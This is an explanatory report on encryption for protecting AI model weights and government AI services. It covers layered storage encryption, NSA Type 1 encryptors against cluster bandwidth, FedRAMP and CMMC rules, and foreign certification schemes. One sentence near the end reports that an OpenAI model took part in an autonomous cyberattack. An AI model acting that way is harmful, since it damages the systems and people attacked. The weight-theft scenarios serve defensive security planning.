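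Most two-layer products are built for vehicles, aircraft and portable equipment. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DTS1X storage solution gains NSA Commercial Solutions for Classified approval* (2026) reports that a Curtiss-Wright storage device can hold data classified up to top secret and has a 10 Gb/s Ethernet connection. That connection has one-fortieth the speed of a single ConnectX-7 network card.

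The choice of data-centre drives is improving. Besides Seagate's drives, the Components List now includes Cigent drives in two common server formats. NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2026) shows that DigiStor's enterprise drives, which use the fast PCIe Gen 5 connection, passed evaluation as encryption engines in August. Neither these drives nor Samsung's PM1743, the self-encrypting drive with a FIPS 140-3 certificate, appear on the June copy of the list. With several possible engines for the hardware layer, the harder problem is now finding an independent software layer that works across thousands of drives.

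### Which thefts would it stop?

The table assumes two working layers on a store that is running normally.

| Threat | Protected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A thief pulls out a drive | Yes | The drive locks, and its contents are also encrypted in software |
| A failed drive goes back to its manufacturer | Yes | Both layers still protect the data, even if nobody could erase it |
| The agency discards old drives | Yes | The keys are elsewhere, and the agency can destroy them |
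| A thief takes a controller with all its drives | Yes, unless the thief also gets the passphrase | Everything locks when the power goes |
| Someone tampers with a controller and leaves it in place | No | The operators will unlock it themselves |
| An intruder controls a server that may read checkpoints | No | The store decrypts whatever the server asks for |
| A storage administrator copies a volume | No | The administrator works on unlocked storage |
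| An attacker reads a controller's memory | No | The keys for both layers are probably there |
| An eavesdropper taps the storage network | No | The data has left both layers by then |

NetApp describes a similarly narrow purpose for NVE, which is to prevent people from reading data on media that has been "repurposed, returned, misplaced or stolen".

An intruder on a training server can get the latest checkpoint without breaking any encryption, because the server has permission to load it. When the intruder requests the file, the store will remove both layers of encryption before sending it, so adding a third layer on the drives would not help.

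NIAP's evaluation does not fill this gap. Training servers read and write checkpoints through ONTAP's networking protocols, but NSE's security target makes no claims about those protocols because the Protection Profile has no requirements for them. The laboratory also did not test how one controller takes over from another. An agency that needs assurance about remote access has to get it from other tests.

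These gaps are more acceptable on a classified network than in most companies. An agency's store sits on a guarded red network, and the people who can reach it normally have security clearances, so NSA can rely on those controls for some threats. An AI company that copied only the two layers of encryption would omit those controls, even though a remote intruder or a dishonest employee is probably a greater danger to its weights than someone carrying away a drive.

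### Protecting a store while it runs

The most useful addition would be encryption that the store cannot remove. A training server would encrypt each checkpoint with a fresh key before sending it to the store. A separate key service would hold the key and release it only to jobs that need that checkpoint. A storage administrator, someone reading a controller's memory, or an eavesdropper on the storage network would then get only an encrypted file. The package's file-encryption designs could provide this if the list had a suitable server product. A company that isn't bound by the list can build it now with a validated software module.

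The key service and the training servers would be the new weak points. Losing a key would make a checkpoint as unrecoverable as losing the drives, so the company would need protected backups of the keys. Anyone who could send commands to the key service could unlock every model. The company could require a second person to approve unusual requests, and keep the master keys in a hardware security module so that nobody could copy them.

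The training servers have to decrypt the weights to use them, so an intruder with full control of an authorised server could still copy them from memory. Encrypting accelerator memory would help against some attackers but not against malicious code inside the training job. The company therefore also has to limit which software can run on those servers and how much data can leave. If it capped outbound traffic from the training network at 10 megabits a second, a 2-terabyte model would take more than 18 days to copy out. An intruder who compressed the weights first would need less time.

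A company can also put most of its checkpoints back into the states that NSA counts as protected. A training run usually needs only its latest few checkpoints to recover from a fault, so the company could move older ones to separate drives, lock both encryption layers and switch the drives off. An intruder on the training network could not read those checkpoints until an operator unlocked the drives again.

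## Can government high-assurance encryptors keep up with an AI cluster?

High-assurance encryptors can keep up with the traffic between two AI sites, but not with the traffic between the accelerators inside one. These encryptors are Type 1 devices, which NSA certifies to protect classified data with one layer of encryption instead of two. The fastest model whose speed is public carries 800 Gb/s in each direction, and a single accelerator in a cluster built in 2025 can send that much over the fabric.

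### Why one layer is enough

Viasat's *KG-142*, the datasheet for a Type 1 Ethernet encryptor, lists MACsec with AES-256-GCM, the same encryption many commercial switches run. The extra assurance comes from NSA's far greater control over how the manufacturer designs and builds the device, and over its keys. Because of that control, NSA accepts a single layer of encryption from such a device.

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs US spy satellites, commissioned a 100 Gb/s Ethernet encryptor. NRO's *Statement of Work for the 100G Ethernet Encryptor* (2015, approved for release in 2019) shows how closely the government supervises such a project. The contractor had to meet two sets of NSA security requirements tailored to the device and document the design well enough for the government to analyse and verify it independently. Anyone working on the device's security functions needed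 at least a Secret clearance. A NIAP laboratory, by contrast, tests a finished commercial product and does not have to see its source code.

In effect, NSA replaces the second layer with a much closer inspection of the first. That should catch more design mistakes, but if the inspectors miss one, no second product protects the data. Outsiders can't judge how often inspectors miss mistakes, because NSA publishes little about its requirements or test results.

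### Keys and custody

Most Type 1 devices are "controlled cryptographic items". The official definition, which the parts dealer WBParts reproduces in *NSN 5810-01-568-9127 KG245X, KG-245X, 0N703009501*, describes them as unclassified but controlled. The organisation that holds them has to account for each one. NRO's contractor needed an account with NSA to keep the keys, circuit boards and finished encryptors on its premises.

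The KG-142 has a port for loading keys and a removable token called a crypto ignition key. The device counts as unclassified when the token is removed, though someone still has to account for it. The KG-142 can use a pre-placed key as the master secret for MACsec. It then has no public-key exchange for a quantum computer to attack, and the same is true of a commercial switch with a pre-shared key.

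General Dynamics' TACLANE encryptors are the main alternative. The newer Ethernet models can use pre-placed keys or receive keys over the network from the government's Key Management Infrastructure. The company said it registers each device with that system before shipping it (General Dynamics Mission Systems, *High Assurance Encryptor Manufacturer Announces Unique KMI-Enabled Product Offering*, 2024).

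One TACLANE model, the C175N, needs less handling and accounting than other Type 1 products, according to Defense Advancement's *High Assurance Internet Protocol Encryptor Receives NSA Certification*, so troops can use it where they might have to leave it behind. But it runs at only 100 megabits a second and protects data only up to Secret.

A private lab can't simply order a Type 1 encryptor. When NSA certified an earlier TACLANE, General Dynamics (2015) said the certification authorised US government organisations to buy it. A lab would presumably need a government contract or sponsor, and someone in government would have to supply the keys.

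### The fastest models

High-assurance encryptors come in two main types. A High Assurance Internet Protocol Encryptor (HAIPE) encrypts IP packets, as IPsec does, and an Ethernet encryptor encrypts Ethernet frames, as MACsec does. The newer Ethernet models follow EDE-CIS, an NSA specification meant to let different manufacturers' devices work together.

Standard MACsec leaves each frame's Ethernet addresses readable. The KG-142 has a tunnel mode that hides them, so someone who taps the fibre can't see which machines inside the two sites are communicating.

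| Device | Traffic | Speed each way | Both directions added | Power | List price | NSA certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACLANE-10G | IP | 10 Gb/s | 20 Gb/s | 210 W | Not published | April 2015 |
| TACLANE-ES10 | Ethernet | 10 Gb/s | 20 Gb/s | 22.5 W | Not published | October 2023 |
| Viasat KG-142 | Ethernet | 100 Gb/s | 200 Gb/s | 141 W | $166,750 | March 2017 |
| TACLANE-ES100 module | Ethernet | 100 Gb/s | 200 Gb/s | Not published | On request | No date found |
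| TACLANE-ES400 module | Ethernet | 400 Gb/s | 800 Gb/s | Not published | On request | No date found |
| TACLANE-ASP chassis with two ES400s | Ethernet | 800 Gb/s | 1,600 Gb/s | Not published | On request | No date found |

General Dynamics' *TACLANE Family of Network Encryptors* gives the power figures for the two 10 Gb/s models, and Viasat (2025) gives the KG-142's price. No latency figure appears to be public for any of these devices, though Viasat describes the KG-142's latency as "near-zero".

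The two manufacturers use "full duplex" differently, so buyers can easily misread the speeds. Viasat's price list describes the KG-142 as "200 Gbps full duplex", which adds the two directions together, so it carries 100 Gbps each way. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *TACLANE E-Series High Speed Encryption Solutions* uses "full-duplex" for the speed in each direction, which is 800 Gb/s for the chassis. The chassis is therefore eight times as fast as the KG-142, although dividing the quoted figures gives four.

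It is also unclear whether an agency can use the fastest models for classified data yet. General Dynamics was still developing the ES100 and the chassis in January 2024. It now advertises the ES100 and ES400 modules and offers operator training for the ES100 but not the ES400. The KG-142 is the fastest model in the table with a clear public record of certification.

HAIPE encryptors have fallen even further behind. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *TACLANE-10G (KG-175X) Encryptor* still describes the 10 Gb/s model, certified in 2015, as the fastest of its kind.

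### Encrypting a fabric of 100,000 accelerators

AI hardware has become much faster over the same period. The figures below are the manufacturers' own, converted to the speed in one direction.

| Component | Speed each way |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA GB300 system (2025), fabric connection per accelerator | 800 Gb/s |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin system (2026), fabric connection per accelerator | 1.6 Tb/s |
| NVIDIA GB300, NVLink connection per accelerator | 7.2 Tb/s |
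| Broadcom Tomahawk 6 switch chip (2025), all ports | 102.4 Tb/s |

NVLink is NVIDIA's short-range network for the accelerators within a rack. It doesn't carry Ethernet frames, so an Ethernet encryptor can't protect it. The same is true of InfiniBand, which many AI clusters use for their fabric instead of Ethernet.

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 accelerators, each with an 800 Gb/s Ethernet connection. The cheapest design would put encryptors beside each accelerator and send encrypted frames through ordinary switches. If the switches had to read the original frames, every link would need encryptors at both ends. A large fabric might have three tiers of links, each with the same total capacity, so there would be 300,000 links and encryptors at 600,000 ends.

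| What the encryptors cover | KG-142s | TACLANE chassis with two ES400s |
|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | 8 | 1 |
| Whole fabric, encryptors beside the accelerators only | 800,000 | 100,000 |
| Whole fabric, both ends of every link | 4,800,000 | 600,000 |
| One site's 10 Tb/s boundary | 100 | 13 |
| Both ends of a 10 Tb/s connection | 200 | 26 |

Even the cheapest fabric design would be impractical with KG-142s. It would need 800,000 of them, which would cost about $133 billion at list price and use 113 megawatts. They would fill about 19,000 racks, whereas the accelerators would fit in about 1,400. Each KG-142 has an AA battery that lasts about two years, so staff would have to replace around 1,100 batteries a day. Viasat predicts an average of 150,000 hours between failures, which implies roughly 128 broken encryptors a day across the cluster.

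The TACLANE chassis would be more manageable, but 100,000 of them would still take up about 2,400 racks, more than the accelerators do. The number would double for Vera Rubin systems.

Latency could be a problem too. A message between distant accelerators in a three-tier fabric crosses six links, so with encryptors at both ends of each link, it would pass through 12. If each added five microseconds, the total would be 60 microseconds, many times the usual delay across such a fabric. An encryptor might well be faster than that, but a buyer can't tell from "near-zero" whether it is fast enough.

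### Encrypting a 10 Tb/s boundary

Agencies normally avoid this problem by keeping the whole fabric inside a guarded building and encrypting classified data only when it leaves.

An agency would need 100 KG-142s at each site to encrypt 10 Tb/s in each direction, plus two or three more per site to cover MACsec's overhead, and some spares. Without those extras, the 200 units for two sites would cost about $33 million at list price and use 28 kilowatts. If accelerators cost $40,000 each, 100,000 of them would cost $4 billion, and the encryptors would add less than 1% to that. With 200 units in service, one would fail about once a month.

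The network would have to spread its traffic across 100 channels at 100 Gb/s each, which is awkward but ordinary engineering. Thirteen TACLANE chassis at each site would do the same job in about a third of a rack. HAIPE encryptors would be a poor choice because each site would need 1,000 of them.

### Sending a checkpoint

A full training checkpoint is larger than the finished model. With one common training method, it holds 14 bytes per parameter: two for the working copy of the weight, four for a more precise copy, and eight for two running averages used to calculate updates. For a model with a trillion parameters, this comes to 14 terabytes, compared with 2 terabytes for the working weights.

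| Speed each way | Full checkpoint, 14 TB | Weights only, 2 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gb/s | 3 hours 7 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 100 Gb/s | 19 minutes | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| 800 Gb/s | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 10 Tb/s | 11 seconds | 2 seconds |

These times assume that the storage at both ends can keep up, and they leave out encryption overhead.

One pair of KG-142s is enough for most backups, because sending a full checkpoint every hour needs an average of only 31 Gb/s. Training can continue during the transfer if the training software first saves the checkpoint to local storage and another program then copies it to the second site.

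Training one model across both sites is more demanding. If each site had to send the other a two-byte update for every parameter during a ten-second training step, that would take 1.6 Tb/s in each direction, or 16 KG-142s at each end. If the sites exchanged updates only once every 100 steps, the average would fall to 16 Gb/s. Some training methods work this way, although exchanging updates less often may affect how well the model learns.

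### Why government encryptors are slower

The market is small, so the government often pays for development itself. NRO commissioned its 100 Gb/s encryptor, and NSA awarded the contract for the 400 Gb/s module, according to General Dynamics (2022). Viasat's prices suggest that hardware is only part of the cost. Viasat sells a 10 Gb/s version of the KG-142 for $82,230 and charges $101,200 for a software licence that lets the same unit run at 100 Gb/s, though the buyer also needs new optical modules. The company presumably has to recover its development and certification costs from relatively few sales.

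Certification adds years. NRO required six major reviews, each with room for up to 20 government representatives, and roughly monthly progress meetings. A design milestone was complete only once the contractor had resolved every major issue to the government's satisfaction. The contractor then had to support the device through certification.

The contract documents that NRO (2019) released cite a May 2014 version of the statement of work. NSA had certified the KG-142, which may have come out of this project, by March 2017, when *ViaSat Delivers 1st NSA-Certified Type 1 100 Gbps Ethernet Encryptor* (ASDNews, 2017) reported the certification. The commercial standard for 100 Gb/s Ethernet was almost seven years old by then. The 400 Gb/s standard was more than four years old when NSA awarded the contract to General Dynamics.

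NRO tried to save time by telling its contractor to use commercial technology wherever possible. It also left some of NSA's mandatory Ethernet features out of the first version. It set aside priority-based flow control for further study, asking what it would cost to add it to a simpler design with a single queue. This feature lets a switch pause one class of traffic when its buffers fill up, instead of dropping packets, and many RoCE fabrics rely on it. An encryptor without it can reach its advertised speed and still be unsuitable for an AI cluster that uses such a fabric.

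Key management would limit a very large installation. An agency can routinely account for 26 controlled devices, but for 100,000 it would need a large staff to track them, load or authorise their keys and deal with losses.

### What is impossible and what is only expensive

AES can run fast enough for an AI cluster. NVIDIA's ConnectX-7, a 400 Gb/s network card, already encrypts traffic, and a chip can run many AES operations in parallel. A certified encryption engine built into each network card could protect a whole Ethernet fabric without separate boxes. NSA would have to approve the design and decide how to control hundreds of thousands of cards and their keys. No such Type 1 card for AI servers appears to be public.

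Until one exists, encrypting a 100,000-accelerator fabric with Type 1 devices is impractical at any realistic budget. Encrypting a 10 Tb/s connection between sites costs little compared with the cluster. For a private lab, getting permission to buy the equipment is the harder problem, so commercial MACsec switches are the realistic option.

A slow boundary also slows theft, but not enough to give a security team time to react. An intruder could send 2 terabytes of weights through one KG-142 in under three minutes, so operators would have to deliberately set a lower cap. The encryptor protects the weights more by restricting where they can go. It exchanges encrypted traffic only with devices that hold matching keys, so the intruder would also need access to a machine at the other site or a way out that bypassed the encryptor.

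## What encryption must an AI service have to be sold to the US government?

An AI lab can sell federal agencies access to its models as a cloud service, though it can't register a CSfC link or order a Type 1 encryptor for itself. If the service handles civilian agencies' most sensitive unclassified data, FedRAMP requires it to encrypt with validated cryptographic modules or patched versions of them. At the next sensitivity level down, which includes OpenAI's service, FedRAMP only recommends this.

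### What data each level admits

Civilian agencies use FedRAMP's levels, and the Department of Defense has its own impact levels (ILs).

| Level | Data it admits | Who approves the service |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP High | Unclassified data whose loss could do severe harm, such as law enforcement or health records | FedRAMP, then each agency that uses it |
| IL4 | Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) | The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), then the military user's authorising official |
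| IL5 | More sensitive CUI, and unclassified National Security Systems | DISA, then the military user's authorising official |
| IL6 | Classified data up to Secret | DISA, then the military user's authorising official |

IL5 can include National Security Systems, which must meet CNSA 2.0 as well as the cloud rules. A connection to an IL6 service needs NSA-approved encryption, such as a CSfC link or a Type 1 device, wherever it leaves guarded space.

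In 2026 FedRAMP replaced its Low, Moderate and High levels with Classes B, C and D and added an entry-level Class A. It also began calling its approval a "certification" to avoid confusion with the authorisation to operate that each agency grants, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). The classes differ in how much assurance the provider has to give, and the assessment firm Schellman warns that they are not security ratings. FedRAMP has said that a Class B system can be more secure than a Class D one.

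### The encryption controls

Both scales draw on NIST's control catalogue, SP 800-53. Four of its controls cover most of the encryption:

- **SC-8** protects data in transit.
- **SC-12** covers how the operator creates, distributes, stores and destroys keys.
- **SC-13** sets the kind of cryptography the system must use.
- **SC-28** protects data at rest.

The catalogue leaves the kind of cryptography blank for each programme to fill in. In its older process, Rev5, FedRAMP fills the blank with "FIPS-validated or NSA-approved". Rev5 also applies SC-8 to traffic inside the service, such as between two servers or between a server and its storage. The provider can physically protect a cable instead of encrypting the traffic on it.

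Meeting these controls can delay a sale. Knox Systems' *FIPS 140-3 vs. 140-2* reports that FedRAMP guidance has described a lack of validated modules as a common barrier to authorisation.

### When an unvalidated patch is allowed

FedRAMP addresses the patching problem by letting providers use the "update stream", the series of updated releases that follows a validated version of a module. For example, if NIST has validated version 3.0 of an encryption library and its developer fixes a flaw in 3.0.1, FedRAMP lets a provider use 3.0.1 even though NIST does not count it as validated. The current rule, FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026), varies by class.

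| Class | Closest old level | Validated modules or their update streams |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | Optional |
| B | Low | Optional |
| C | Moderate | Recommended |
| D | High | Required |

Providers in every class must list the modules that protect federal customer data and say which are validated. They should also set up agency accounts to use validated modules or update streams by default, where these are available.

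The allowance has two limits. The original module needs an active validation, so many update streams stopped qualifying when FIPS 140-2 certificates ended in September. In October FedRAMP added that an update stream does not cover new algorithms. If version 3.1 of the library adds ML-KEM, a Class D provider can't count that code as validated until NIST validates it, which may delay the move to quantum-resistant encryption.

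Under its January 2025 policy, FedRAMP also generally preferred patching to keeping a validated module with known flaws. That policy required providers to submit major new versions to the CMVP within six months of release, according to SafeLogic's *FedRAMP and FIPS 140 Compliance*. The 2026 rule has no such deadline, so a provider could apparently run patched code for years while the original certificate lasts.

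This is a sensible compromise for Class D. Class C is harder to reconcile with NIST's rules, because a service can get that certification with unvalidated encryption, which NIST counts as no protection. The agency therefore has to read the provider's list of modules to find out whether the encryption is validated.

### What FedRAMP 20x changes

FedRAMP 20x is a faster process that the government announced in March 2025. Providers supply measurements called Key Security Indicators, many of them automatically, whereas Rev5 relied on long written descriptions. During the pilot, FedRAMP's *Using Cryptographic Modules* recommended validated modules at the Moderate level but allowed providers not to use them everywhere if they had "sound reasons" and documented them.

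FedRAMP 20x is still new. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported that Perplexity, an AI search company, earned the first Class C certification under the full 20x rules in the autumn of 2026. Nobody had yet earned a Class D certification through 20x, so companies seeking the High level still had to use Rev5. FedScoop reported that Rev5 will remain available until 11 June 2027.

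The new encryption rule already applies to companies seeking their first 20x certification. Rev5 providers have to meet it from 1 January 2027, with a grace period until 1 June.

### One prompt, from laptop to model

Suppose an analyst at a civilian agency sends a prompt to an AI service that is certified at the High level and runs on cloud servers the AI company rents.

| Stage | Does FedRAMP require validated encryption? | Who normally supplies it |
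|---|---|---|
| Analyst's laptop to the service's front end | Yes | The agency at one end, the AI company or its cloud provider at the other |
| Front end to the server running the model | Yes, or physical protection | The AI company's TLS software or the cloud provider's network |
| Between servers that share one large model | Yes, or physical protection | The cloud provider |
| Accelerator memory while the model runs | No | Nobody |
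| Saved conversations, logs and backups | Yes | The cloud provider's storage |
| Keys for the saved data | Yes | The cloud provider's key service |

At every stage, the provider can use an update stream instead of a validated module. The front end decrypts the prompt to decide where to send it, then encrypts it again. The answer returns by the same route.

The requirement is hardest to meet with encryption at the third stage, because neither NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 nor Amazon's Nitro networking module has a FIPS 140-3 certificate. A provider could encrypt this traffic in validated software, which would be slower, or rely on physical protection of the cables.

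The agency can also make a mistake at the first stage. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* tells developers to send FedRAMP requests to a separate government address. A program that used the company's ordinary address would send its prompts outside the certified service, even though TLS would still encrypt them.

### Do reviewers check the route?

FedRAMP's reviewers try to trace data in this way, but they have approved a service without being able to do so. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit.”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026), a ProPublica article, describes the review of GCC High, a Microsoft office suite for government customers. FedRAMP asked for diagrams showing where each part of GCC High encrypted and decrypted data. Microsoft said this was too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with email alone. Former reviewers said they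 never got beyond email, although Amazon and Google routinely provided such detail.

FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway. According to one former reviewer, two assessment firms hired by Microsoft had privately told FedRAMP that they struggled to get enough information. One of the firms, Kratos, denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. Microsoft says that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, that it supplied the information in other ways, and that its products meet federal requirements.

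This shows that a FedRAMP High authorisation can be weaker evidence about encryption than the written controls suggest, though it does not show that GCC High sent data unencrypted. Under 20x, automated measurements could reveal an unencrypted connection missing from the written description, but only if the provider measures every connection.

### Whose authorisation is it?

An AI lab can get its own authorisation or offer its model through a cloud company that already has one. The second route is quicker, and the cloud company then supplies much of the encryption. The table combines official listings with the companies' own statements.

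| Offering | Whose authorisation | FedRAMP | DoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise and API | OpenAI's | Class C (Moderate), 20x pilot | None found |
| OpenAI models in Microsoft's Azure Government | Microsoft's | High | IL4 to IL6 |
| Anthropic's Claude for Government | Unclear | High | None found |
| Claude through Amazon Bedrock | Amazon's | High | IL4 to IL6 |
| Claude through Google Vertex | Google's | High | None found |
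| Google's Gemini for Government | Google's | Class B (Low), 20x pilot | IL5 |
| xAI's Grok Enterprise for Government | xAI's, if approved | Seeking High | IL5 planned |

OpenAI (2026) announced its own authorisation in April. The FedRAMP listing shows only one letter from an agency authorising its use, though FedRAMP admits that its records understate how widely agencies use the pilot services. For more sensitive work, OpenAI points agencies to ChatGPT Gov, which an agency runs in its own cloud account, and to Amazon's GovCloud. Microsoft announced the Azure approvals in 2025.

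Claude for Government's FedRAMP High status may belong to Palantir rather than Anthropic. Anthropic describes the service as its own FedRAMP High product, but in 2025 it joined FedStart, a programme that runs other companies' software inside an environment for which Palantir holds the authorisation. FedRAMP listed Anthropic's separate application under 20x as not yet certified. Buying through an authorised cloud company does not guarantee that the product is authorised. Claude Enterprise is sold on Amazon's marketplace, but Anthropic says it has no FedRAMP authorisation.

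The two scales can differ widely, as they do for Gemini. FedRAMP lists Gemini for Government in the class closest to Low, while the Pentagon said in December 2025 that the version on its GenAI.mil platform was approved for IL5. Later that month, the Pentagon announced plans to add Grok at the same level.

xAI has the least to show on the civilian side. The Department of Agriculture is sponsoring its application, and the review could take about two years, according to FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization*. A FedRAMP listing that appears to be xAI's has been in process under Rev5 since April 2026. At that pace the review would outlast Rev5 itself. Several agencies already use Grok to some degree.

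### The dispute over Claude

An authorisation doesn't oblige anyone to buy the service. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its objections to its models being used for mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. In August a California judge found one such designation to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

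In September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority accepted the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing military tasks. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Morse (2026) expected the full court to grant one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

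Pentagon customers therefore have little use for Claude's IL5 and IL6 approvals through Amazon for now. The dispute is about who controls the model's behaviour, which encryption does not address.

### Contractors that hold CUI

A defence contractor that puts controlled unclassified information (CUI) into an AI service must itself meet NIST SP 800-171, which requires FIPS-validated cryptography wherever the contractor uses encryption to keep CUI confidential. The Pentagon checks compliance through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), and outside assessments for many contracts were due to begin on 10 November 2026.

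CMMC Level 2, the usual level for CUI, has a maximum score of 110. A contractor loses five points if it fails to encrypt CUI where required, and three if it encrypts with an unvalidated module. With a score of at least 88, it can get a conditional certification despite the unvalidated module, but must replace the module within 180 days. If a validated module is patched and its certificate no longer covers it, the contractor can treat this as a "temporary deficiency" and record a plan to fix it.

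Contractors would be safest using modules with active certificates, because only an agency can accept the risk of a historical module on the government's behalf. The end of FIPS 140-2 may therefore force contractors to update laptops, firewalls and VPNs that still work.

Defence contracts also require any outside cloud service that holds CUI to meet FedRAMP's Moderate baseline or an equivalent. Anthropic says a third party has attested that Claude Enterprise meets SP 800-171, and Anthropic considers this sufficient for CUI. The attestation may not satisfy the cloud requirement, because the Moderate baseline includes many more controls. A Class C service could meet FedRAMP's requirements but not SP 800-171's, because FedRAMP would let it use unvalidated modules that SP 800-171 does not accept for CUI.

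### Where the boundary stops

FedRAMP certifies a service, of which the model is only one component. According to Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, OpenAI added its GPT-5.6 models to the FedRAMP service in August 2026, weeks after one of them took part in an autonomous cyberattack. The certification shows an agency how the service handles prompts and answers, but very little about how the company made or stored the model.

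Under FedRAMP 20x, the assessment covers equipment that is likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Anything that meets neither test is out of scope, as whalermike notes in *FedRAMP 20x Moderate Pilot active*. A training cluster that never receives an agency's prompts clearly fails the first test.

The second test is more arguable. Someone who tampered with a model during training could make it give an agency false answers or leak its data, so an assessor might want to examine how the company protects against tampering when it moves new models into the service. But stealing a copy of the master weights would not expose or alter any agency data, so it would fall outside both tests.

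The criteria that FedRAMP (2025) used to move AI services up its queue also focused on customer data. They required a provider to keep customers' data separate and to stop any "model information from training on customer data" from leaving the customer's environment without permission. They did not cover how the provider protected the model itself.

Even inside the boundary, the encryption rule covers federal customer data, not the model weights, which belong to the lab. The service's copy of the weights is probably encrypted along with everything else on those drives, but the rule does not require it. Selling through several clouds also creates more copies. To offer Claude at IL6, Amazon has to keep Claude's weights in a region built for Secret data. That region may protect its copy better than Anthropic protects its own, but a thief can target whichever copy is easiest to steal.

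## What do other governments require?

Most US allies use the Common Criteria to check ordinary commercial products, but each decides which encryptors may carry its classified data. For example, a switch on NSA's Components List would need separate German approval before it could protect even Germany's lowest grade of classified information. China and South Korea also expect products to run their own national algorithms, which many American products do not support.

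### Who approves a product, and what they inspect

| Country | Who approves products | Do evaluators see source code? | Do foreign certificates count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), for classified data | Probably, for classified data | Yes, for ordinary products |
| Germany | Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), for classified data | Usually | Not in place of BSI's approval |
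| France | National cybersecurity agency (ANSSI) | Yes, from the middle level upwards | Not in place of ANSSI's approval |
| Canada | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, jointly with NIST for modules | Module laboratories do | US and Canadian module certificates are the same |
| Australia | Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), for SECRET and above | Not public | Yes, below SECRET |
| China | Certification bodies under the State Cryptography Administration | Laboratories may, but officials may not demand it | No |
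| South Korea | National Intelligence Service, for modules | Probably | Common Criteria certificates do, module certificates do not |

Germany inspects encryption products closely even at the lowest of its four classification levels, VS-NfD ("for official use only"). Agencies need BSI-approved products to encrypt information at this level. A government user normally has to request the approval, so a vendor without a government customer may be unable to start the process. Unlike NIAP's laboratories, BSI's evaluators study the design and usually the source code.

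France distinguishes between certification, which shows that a product passed its tests, and qualification, which means that the state also recommends it. For qualification, ANSSI considers whether it can trust the vendor to maintain the product. According to ANSSI's *Post-quantum cryptography (PQC)*, current regulation of cryptography covers only classified and "Restricted" data, critical infrastructure, and the products that ANSSI certifies or qualifies. The agency has no plans to regulate other uses.

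Britain stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in 2019 but still accepts those from other countries. NCSC's own cryptographers concentrate on products for classified data and can work with developers during product design.

### What a FIPS certificate is worth in Canada and Australia

Canada runs the module validation programme jointly with NIST, so a FIPS 140-3 certificate counts equally in Canada and the United States. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's guide for buyers, *Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*, treats data encrypted with unvalidated cryptography as plaintext, as NIST does. It also says that a validated product is correctly implemented. This overstates what validation shows, because NIST warns that a product can misuse the module inside it. The guide does warn buyers that validation does not cover the vendor's ownership, reliability or supply chain.

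A notice from the Government of Canada (2025) will require validated modules in new digital contracts. It covers data up to Protected B, the middle of three grades of sensitive unclassified information. Departments with more sensitive data have to ask the Cyber Centre what to use.

Australia gives a FIPS certificate less weight. Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for cryptography* (2026) ranks the evidence a buyer should look for:

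1. A Common Criteria evaluation against a Protection Profile that ASD endorses.
2. FIPS 140-3 validation.
3. Algorithm testing under the CAVP.
4. A Common Criteria evaluation against one of the general assurance levels.
5. An independent review by a reputable organisation.

Agencies need the first kind of evidence for sensitive and PROTECTED data, although they may use another product if no suitable evaluated one exists. For SECRET and TOP SECRET data, they need "high assurance" equipment that ASD has approved, much like an American Type 1 device.

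ASD prefers validated modules for ML-KEM and ML-DSA but does not require them. Australian agencies can therefore adopt the new algorithms without waiting for a certificate, but they have less assurance that the code is sound. This seems a reasonable choice for protecting traffic that someone may already be recording, since so few validated versions are available.

### Europe's common certificate

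*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* created EUCC, a single Common Criteria scheme for the European Union. National schemes in the EU have been unable to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026, according to atsec's *One year of EUCC*. A vendor can now get one certificate for the whole EU instead of relying on agreements between national schemes.

EUCC has two levels, "substantial" and "high", which depend on how hard the laboratory looks for vulnerabilities. According to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a laboratory needs accreditation for both levels and must also be authorised by a national authority for "high". The Common Criteria rules give the evaluator access to source code at "high" but not at "substantial", so a buyer who wants someone to have examined the code should look for the higher level.

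Under EUCC, vendors can write their own security requirements instead of using a Protection Profile. This makes two EUCC-certified switches harder to compare than two on NIAP's list, although evaluators can examine a particular product more deeply under EUCC.

### National algorithms in China and South Korea

China's Cryptography Law, in force since 2020, reserves "core" and "common" cryptography for state secrets and classes all other cryptography as "commercial". Certification of commercial products is generally voluntary, but testing can be mandatory for products that affect national security or the public interest. Operators of critical infrastructure must use commercial cryptography where other rules require it, and assess whether they are using it properly.

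The standard Chinese algorithms do the same jobs as the ones in American products:

- **SM2** uses elliptic curves for signatures and key establishment.
- **SM3** is a hash function with a 256-bit output.
- **SM4** encrypts data with a 128-bit key.

A network card that accelerates only AES would leave SM4 to slower software. SM4's key is also too short for CNSA 2.0, which requires AES-256, and a quantum computer could break SM2 as it could other elliptic-curve algorithms. A company that must satisfy both the US and Chinese governments would probably need separate equipment or two configurations of the same product.

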